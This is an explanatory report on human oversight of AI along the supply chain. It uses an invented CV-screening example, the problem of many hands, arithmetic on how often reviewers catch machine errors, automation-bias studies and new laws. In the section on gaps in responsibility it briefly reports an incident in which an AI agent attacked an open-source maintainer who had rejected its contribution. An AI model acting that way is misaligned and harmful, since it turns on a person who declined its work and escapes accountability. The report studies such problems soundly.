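# Human oversight across the AI supply chain, from lawmakers to end users

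## The people in the chain and what each can oversee

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement that lets people understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. EU lawmakers wrote versions of it into the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and the AI Act in 2024, and firms that use AI in sensitive areas often present it as a critical safeguard. The AI supply chain is the set of organisations and people involved with a system, from those who supply its data and base model to the person it affects. Most systems pass through many of them before reaching the one person at a screen whom the term "human oversight" tends to bring to mind, and several have a chance to catch a fault earlier.

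*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identified relationships among about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 large model providers and searching news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards. That figure reflects the breadth of the industry rather than the length of any one product's chain, and coverage is densest around the large model firms where the search began. Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. A firm can be both, and user data often flow back up to improve the model, so they prefer to speak of a network. "Chain" is still convenient for the path from one model to one affected person.

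### An invented example: screening CVs

In this invented case, a logistics company advertises for an operations planner and receives 600 applications. It has bought a CV-screening tool from a vendor, which built the tool on a general-purpose language model trained by another firm. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other firms build it into their products. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the 30 highest. Overnight, it sends rejections to the other 570 applicants.

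One of the 570 applicants had planned freight for eleven years and then spent two years caring for a parent. The tool ranked her 41st, partly because the general-purpose model had learned from its training text to associate career gaps with weak candidates. An engineer at the vendor had also instructed the model to favour "steady progression" in the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every CV). The validator, who tested the tool but had not built it, used sample CVs with hardly any gaps. The company's HR manager set the cut-off at 30, and the recruiter read only those 30 CVs.

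| Person | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker | Complaints, expert advice and lobbying about hiring tools in general; probably never this tool | The duties that every firm in the chain has to meet |
| Model engineer | The model's training data, test results and known weaknesses; not that a vendor uses it to rank planners | The model's training, and what its documentation tells buyers |
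| Vendor engineer | The system prompt, the scoring code and the model's outputs; not the model's training data | The prompt, the scoring rule, the choice of model and the recruiter's screen |
| Validator | Scores on the test CVs, and whatever files the vendor hands over | Nothing in the tool itself, but the verdict: pass, fail, or pass with conditions |
| HR manager | The vendor's documents, the validator's report and monthly totals | Whether the company uses the tool, for which posts and with what cut-off |
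| Recruiter | Thirty CVs with their scores, and the others only on request | Who gets an interview |
| Applicant | Her own CV and a rejection email | What she submits, and whether she asks questions or complains |

EU law calls the vendor the provider, because it markets the tool under its own name, and the logistics company the deployer, because it uses the tool under its own authority. The recruiter is the end user, and the applicant is the affected person. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves "deployer" for the firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model to a particular use.

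Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. Developers know their model's limitations but not how others will use it. The firms in the middle customise the model for the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why people further down the chain may not be told about a risk, and all three could apply to the CV case. The model firm may have noticed the association with career gaps and kept the finding confidential, or it may never have looked. The third possibility is that the risk arose only in combination, with the association and the instruction about steady progression together producing the 41 when each would have had little effect alone.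 This is the most difficult case for oversight, because each engineer could inspect their own part thoroughly and find little wrong.

According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, each organisation in a chain can see only the instructions it added itself, though any of the others' instructions may significantly alter the model's behaviour. The logistics company could add an instruction to treat carers fairly without knowing that it contradicted the vendor's. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit on what one actor can see along the chain the "accountability horizon".

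### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI name three ways to secure human oversight. A human in the loop must act before the system's output takes effect. A human on the loop watches and can intervene in a system that acts by itself. A human in command decides at a high level how the system works, including whether the organisation uses it and for what purpose.

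All three can occur in one product. The recruiter is in the loop for the 30 people on the shortlist, because none of them gets an interview until she chooses. She is not in the loop for the other 570, whose rejections go out without her. If the HR manager has a dashboard with a button that pauses the overnight emails, the manager is on the loop for those 570. The manager is also in command, having decided to use the tool and where to set the cut-off. So a company could truthfully tell applicants that it has a human in the loop, even though no person considers 95 per cent of them.

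The label also doesn't specify how much the person can do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort set-ups with a method from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They describe the machine as a program that pauses at certain points for a person to answer a question. A question is "real" if its possible answers lead to different sets of possible results, not counting the option to halt everything. In what they call trivial monitoring, there are no real questions, so the person can only let the program run or stop it. In endpoint action, there is exactly one real question, and the program then stops with the answer as its result. In involved interaction, there is more than one, perhaps with no fixed limit, and the person and machine pass the work back and forth.

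The manager's pause button is trivial monitoring. It lets the manager hold back rejections but not turn any of them into an interview. The recruiter's choice from the shortlist is an endpoint action, which gives her no say in how the tool ranked the 600. Involved interaction would require a different product, in which she first specified what experience mattered, looked at some borderline CVs, corrected the scores and had the tool rank everyone again. Chiodo and colleagues expect the most from such set-ups, partly because every real question reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point.

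They argue from structure, treating the person as a fixed source of answers and leaving aside, at that stage, whether the answers are any good. They do acknowledge that people are not abstract answering devices: twenty yes-or-no questions are in principle equivalent to one choice from a list, but the list would have more than a million entries (2²⁰). They also cite earlier work by Sterz and others, which holds that an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Judging by the table, the recruiter lacks most of the necessary understanding and, for the 570, much of the power to intervene.

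More involvement also has a drawback. Chiodo and colleagues find that the set-ups that make a decision easier to explain also make it harder to tell who is responsible for it. If the recruiter and the tool had exchanged corrections all afternoon, there would be a fuller record of how the applicant ended up on 41, but it would be much less clear who was responsible.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

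The applicant might want to know not only whose doing it was, but also who has to explain it to her and who has to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability and overlook the duty to answer for what one did.

Responsibility here means having contributed to an outcome. Under the usual criteria, which Thompson (2014) gives in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, a person is responsible insofar as their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. The vendor engineer who wrote the line about steady progression meets the first criterion. Whether ignorance excuses the engineer is arguable. Thompson's test would be fairly strict, because he expects competent people to anticipate common patterns of fault even if they cannot foresee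 the particular case, and career gaps are common in CVs.

Most of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If the applicant complains, a regulator could summon the HR manager to account for an instruction the manager has never read. This would not be improper. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a society may designate people as accountable because of their position in a hierarchy, their ability to explain or their ability to pay, even if they did not directly cause the harm. It may also be unclear to whom the manager should answer, because the instruction made rejection more likely for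 everyone with a gap in their CV, not only the applicant.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm. If a court orders the logistics company to pay the applicant damages, the company is liable, and neither the engineer nor the manager pays anything. A real court might decide otherwise, but the three roles can fall on different parties, as they do here with the vendor engineer, the HR manager and the company.

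The recruiter may get the blame, because the manager can accurately say that a recruiter reviews every shortlist. Chiodo and colleagues describe this position with Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The human takes the blame and the faulty system stays in use. Thompson objects to such mismatches between blame and responsibility partly because they are unfair and partly because of the incentives they create. Punishing people who could not reasonably think themselves responsible does little to encourage care in those who were, so the vendor engineer in this case has no reason to change the prompt.

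### The problem of many hands

The mismatch is older than AI. In a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it its usual name, the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that the two customary answers, holding either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole responsible, distort the idea of responsibility. He defended a personal standard that depends on what each individual caused and willed.

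Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, later restated her analysis, which identifies the problem at four levels. First, companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions. Second, separate groups within a company write separate parts and rely on code from elsewhere. Third, the finished system depends on other systems, and fourth, it depends on hardware. At every level, the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from where someone made the decision behind it.

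Machine learning increases the number of people involved in building a system. Different people may define the task, assemble the data, choose a type of model, train many versions, select the best by some measure and monitor it in use, and a bias that enters with the data can grow during selection. Many developers, like the CV vendor, also start from a model that another firm has trained, which many other people helped to make. This makes harms harder to trace to their source, but Cooper and colleagues regard tracing them as a technical challenge that people can address, not as a limit on what anyone could ever know.

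Nissenbaum described three further barriers, which in practice people use as excuses. One is to treat errors as "bugs" that nobody could have avoided. The vendor might say, for example, that no scoring tool is perfect. Another is to blame the computer, as the recruiter does if she says that the system gave the applicant a 41. The last is ownership without liability, where a firm keeps the profits from its software but disclaims responsibility for harm in its terms of service. Each excuse works better when many people are involved, because any of them can use it and blame the next person.

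### What another pair of hands adds

In his later article, Thompson is more hopeful about finding responsible individuals than the name of the problem suggests. He argues that much depends on how one describes the outcome. There may be no answer to who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but there may well be an answer to who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody in particular made the hiring process unfair to carers, but a particular person chose test CVs with hardly any gaps. Thompson criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to be this precise. The commission reported that "information was not shared", which gave reformers no clue which office had failed to share it.

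Thompson accepts that even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes making named people responsible for future oversight of the organisation's design, and for correcting it or recommending changes, so that there is someone to ask if it fails again. He notes the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined duties. His cases are terrorism, an oil spill and a financial crisis, which each led to an official inquiry, whereas a rejected job application rarely does.

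Many of those who advised the US government on AI also wanted accountability to cover the whole supply chain. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration reports good reasons to hold developers accountable, because they have privileged knowledge, and deployers, because they control the context. It concludes that both should be accountable. Reed and colleagues likewise reject putting the full burden on one party, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, a large supplier in such chains, funded their research, but their argument would extend duties to suppliers rather than relieve them of duties.

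The opposing worry is that sharing responsibility can leave no one responsible. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements leave no one who could answer for the outcome, however hard people try. They drew up 20 conditions from 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with tools, without a person directing each one). In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person who ran the agent. This single case, chosen as an illustration, shows that such gaps in responsibility exist but not how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues also claim only that effort fails while the arrangement persists, so a different arrangement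 might leave someone to answer. On that point they are closer to Thompson than their title suggests. The CV case is milder because everyone in it can be identified and has an employer.

Adding people to the chain can add accountability or spread it until nobody is accountable. Suppose the logistics company responds to the complaint by appointing a second reviewer. If this person reads the same 30 CVs and countersigns the recruiter's choice, the company gains a second signature and the recruiter can share the blame. If the second reviewer instead has to sample the 570 rejections each week, can reopen any of them and must report patterns to the vendor, someone is now responsible for finding one more fault in the chain. Even then, the arrangement does little good unless people tend to notice when a machine's answer is wrong.

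## How often a human check catches a machine's error

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers notice a machine's mistakes, just as it can measure how often the machine makes them. For a yes/no decision, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, three numbers are enough. The system is wrong at a rate e. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share f of its right ones. The errors left at the end are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

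final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

### When review makes things worse

Suppose a screening tool decides on 10,000 CVs and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and a recruiter then reviews every decision. She corrects 40 per cent of the 500 wrong decisions, which removes 200 errors, and overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285. The company ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than if it had used the tool alone. Errors increase even though she overturns only a small share of the right decisions, because there were 19 right decisions for every wrong one.

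Review reduces the number of errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives the break-even condition:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

| System's error rate (e) | Ratio c/f that review must exceed | Highest f for a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

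The recruiter's ratio is about 13, short of the 19 she needs. Solving the same condition for e shows that she would help with any tool that is wrong more than f/(c + f) of the time, about 7 per cent in her case. A reviewer therefore needs a higher ratio to improve on a more accurate tool, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that it costs more to keep reviewers vigilant as errors become rarer.

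This assumes that missing a machine error does as much damage as overturning a right decision. If it does twice as much, the required ratio halves to 9.5 and the recruiter is worth having. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour may do far more harm than an unnecessary recall, even a fairly inaccurate reviewer can be worthwhile.

The result also depends on which cases she sees. Suppose that 200 of the tool's 500 errors fall among 1,000 borderline CVs and she reviews only those. She corrects 80 errors and wrongly changes 24 correct decisions, which leaves 444 errors. Her skill is the same as before, but one in five of the decisions she reviews is now wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though it includes no tests of reviewers.

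The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is easy to count but shows little about whether reviewers are correcting errors or introducing them. The recruiter who reviewed all 10,000 CVs changed 485 decisions, 285 of them wrongly. That override rate of 4.85 per cent might reassure a manager who knew that the tool was wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Few studies report both c and f. *EduPanel* (2026), which tests a panel of three AI agents that judge teaching videos, comes close because its experiment planted errors in the agents' output. Experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. If each disagreement had overturned an output, review would have helped only where the system was wrong more than 18.5 per cent of the time. This estimate is generous to human review, since experts often recognised a bad output without changing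 their own ratings. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, uses a higher rate. It assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors that an AI flags for them, and also tries 60 and 100 per cent. These rates are assumed rather than measured, and they cover only errors already pointed out to the reviewer.

### Several checks in a row

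A supply chain offers more than one chance to catch an error. If three checks each catch half of the errors, independently of one another, 12.5 per cent of the errors remain (½ × ½ × ½). But if all three miss the same errors, 50 per cent remain, because the second and third checks catch nothing new.

The CV case from the previous section is closer to the second situation, because neither the HR manager nor the recruiter could have noticed the career-gap problem that the validator missed. Adding a second AI model to check the first may not help much either. *Beyond accuracy* compares several configurations of one model family and cautions that agreement among them is not independent evidence that they are right.

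The 12.5 per cent also assumes that no reviewer overturns a right decision. If each of the three reviewers catches half of the errors they see (c = 0.5) but overturns 3 per cent of the right decisions (f = 0.03), 500 errors in 10,000 decisions become 535, then 551, then 559, even though each reviewer can also correct the previous one's mistakes. With more such reviewers, the share of wrong decisions would level off at f/(c + f), or about 566 in 10,000. After that, only a lower f or a higher c would reduce the errors.

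### Too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term, and the early research came from aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the literature's distinction between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Both kinds of error lower c.

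The starkest figures for errors of commission come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, one of nine studies that Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7 per cent when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5 and 82.3 per cent. The results for wrong suggestions are in effect values of c, from about 20 to 45 per cent, but the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*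 (2026), much of the empirical work on oversight is similarly limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The sample was small and was chosen to include many AI errors. Still, an organisation that estimated c from its staff's unaided performance would have put it at 71 per cent, which is far too high.

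More recent experiments with experts have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An older review by Goddard and others found rates of 6 to 11 per cent across several medical fields, and a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that the risk of a wrong clinical judgment rose by 26 per cent when the system erred. The 7 per cent differs from 1 − c because it excludes cases the expert would have got wrong anyway.

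An expert can shift a tumour percentage partway towards the AI's estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the AI's advice moved each estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If a recruiter first scores a CV at 70, the tool gives it 40 and she settles on 55, the weight is 0.5. In earlier research, people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice on average. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own did. Time pressure made the wrongful reversals larger but not more frequent.

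Any such rate also depends on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that 51 participants over-relied on an AI classifier in 15.6 per cent of trials when judged against the images' original labels, but in 7.8 per cent when judged against an independent standard set by radiologists. In every case that remained under the radiologists' standard, the participant had agreed with the AI that nothing was wrong when something was. That pattern partly reflects the images, because the classifier raised no false alarms on the clear negatives that participants could have accepted.

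People also rely too much on advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which human expertise swayed people even more than algorithmic expertise. It is therefore doubtful that a second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's verdict provides an independent check.

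Spatola also found that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the systems that gave direct answers later gave wrong guidance, people had become worse at spotting even obvious errors. His article is written for policymakers and gives no sample or effect sizes. The finding is consistent with the mammogram experiment, where ten correct suggestions were apparently enough for people to trust the system.

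### Too little trust, and the wrong kind

People also reject correct advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it raises f. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task to members of the US public and to cadets at the West Point military academy. Participants answered first, then received advice and could change their answer. Members of the public followed AI advice from a right answer to a wrong one in 9.0 per cent of the relevant cases, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than this. Under the break-even condition, rejecting correct advice is the more worrying failure when the system is usually right.

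The largest experiment on hiring found both problems in the same people. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, all then linked to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. They used the results to train two versions of an AI adviser. The "generic" version, which took gender and nationality into account, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" version had no access to gender or nationality.

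They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but not for Germans, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women.

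Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes individual choices well, but the biased adviser still changed who got the job. The 477 people in the generic group made more than 5,700 choices, so even a slight influence in one direction added up. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the adviser.

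A University of Washington experiment found much closer agreement with a biased AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled race. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions so that they could control the bias. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people picked the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, whereas without AI they chose evenly between groups. The experiment's design may explain the difference from the European result, because when candidates are equally good, reviewers lose nothing by following the tool and no single choice looks wrong. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

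Someone who reviews one case at a time cannot see errors that show up only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Their clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez describes the eventual evaluation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

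### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

So far we have treated c as fixed. If people lose skill by working with a machine, c would fall over time, and they would be less able to take over from a broken system than the organisation assumes.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy after they start using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. According to Sánchez, the study compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The share of procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or some other trend might account for part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical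 AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

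| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. Their count also leaves out the smallest polyps, where such software helps a good deal and a loss of vigilance might show first. Nor does their result for experienced endoscopists rule out a loss, since the lower end of its confidence interval would correspond to a fall from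 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The Polish design more closely matches an organisation that uses AI in some cases and expects unaided vigilance in the rest, but it provides weaker evidence.

### Failures that start elsewhere in the set-up

A low c may have little to do with the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues, whose types of human-in-the-loop set-up appear in the previous section, also sort the ways such set-ups fail into five categories. They drew these categories from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and compared them with the literature.

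| Where the set-up fails | Examples from Chiodo and colleagues | What it could be in the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Biased outputs, unexpected inputs | The tool marks down career gaps |
| Process and workflow | Too little power or time to intervene, late notification | Rejections go out overnight |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, poor training | The recruiter's screen shows 30 CVs of 600 |
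| Human component | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The recruiter takes the scores at face value |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or workplace demands | Managers expect a shortlist within minutes |

They expect different set-ups to fail in different ways. Someone who can only stop the process is especially prone to fatigue and automation bias. Someone who makes a single decision at the end depends heavily on what the screen shows at that moment. When a person and a machine pass work back and forth, roles can become unclear, and many small exchanges can look like scrutiny while changing very little.

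The main example is a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The driver's task was to watch and take over if necessary, and she had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers had not programmed it to recognise pedestrians away from a crossing, and it spent 4.1 seconds classifying her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down and allegedly watching a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. A more attentive driver might have prevented the death. But for anyone relying on the warning, the chance of catching the error, c, was practically zero.

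### Explanations, training, first judgements and planted errors

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which they increased over-reliance, and some in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Spatola adds that people need a reason to scrutinise the output. An explanation may achieve little by itself. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals who used the generic AI could see on the screen that being male had earned an applicant a higher grade, yet the outcome still shifted against women. Many explanations are also approximations that software computes after the model has answered. Sánchez points out that these may not match how the model reached its answer, so a persuasive one can raise trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong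 ones.

There is little evidence on whether training helps people catch a machine's errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Some received suggestions into which the researchers had put serious errors for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may have helped somewhat, since there was no untrained group for comparison, but it did not fully protect them from the errors. The West Point cadets' lower rate of automation bias is not evidence for training either, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Experience in the task seems to help more reliably. Rosbach's more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, and the more experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less.

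Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the "cognitive forcing functions" that reduce over-reliance. But the person has to do the whole task, which loses much of the time automation would save. Deciding first may also make people more likely to reject good advice. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* all committed to an answer first, then rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice at once, so it cannot show that commitment was the cause. The method probably suits decisions where a missed error would be serious and the initial judgment is quick.

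Planting known errors among the cases is mainly a way to measure c, because an organisation can't tell how many errors a checker missed unless it knows the right answers. A precise measurement needs a fair number of planted errors. If a recruiter catches 20 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 54 per cent. Her own impression is no substitute for this test, because people can misjudge their own performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

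Planted errors can also reveal why a check fails. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) put single wrong figures into AI-written company briefs and had another AI model check them against the financial statements. Allowed one lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, and further lookups brought diminishing returns. In one of the experiments, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the misses came from reviews that had not looked up such a line. The paper warns that this is not direct evidence about people, but an organisation could run the same test on its staff to find out whether they need more time or better judgment.

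### When people do improve the result

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group. This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists alone. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial does not show what the radiologists added.

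One trial, by Goh and colleagues, did include the machine alone. In it, 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76 per cent and those without scored 74, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez hypothesises that the result differs from screening because the output is harder to check. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a more accurate one would make it even harder for a reviewer to correct as many errors as they introduce.

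Broader research up to 2024 showed a similar pattern. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to do better than either alone, perhaps because those people could tell when to trust the AI.

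*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and the reviewer has to check whether the case meets a list of legal requirements. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but with its help they did better than the assistant alone on most of them. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its mistakes. As in screening scans, reviewers could reject one recommendation and still use the rest, because the assistant advised on each requirement separately.

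## What lawmakers decide and what they delegate

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on conditions she doesn't choose, such as which cases reach her, how long she has for each and whether she can change the result. Lawmakers can set some of these conditions for every firm at once, but they tend to write broad laws and leave the details to regulators, standards committees and firms.

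### Five instruments

The simplest instrument is a ban, which suits uses that no human check would make acceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine banned practices. The newest ban takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Lawmakers can also require a person to make the decision. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will do this for dismissals and discipline from 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files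 and witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system.

The corroboration rule partly addresses automation bias, because a reviewer who finds no evidence either way has to discard the output instead of letting it stand. But if the reviewer uses the same faulty data as the system, both may reach the same wrong conclusion. The statute also does not define "primarily". Depending on how courts read that word, an employer that describes a score as one factor among several might not have to corroborate it or notify the worker.

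SB 947 is a narrower version of an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied to even the most innocuous tools. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Because SB 947 does not cover hiring, it would not help the applicant in the CV case even if the logistics company were Californian. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). California has taken a similar approach to medicine with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace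 a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

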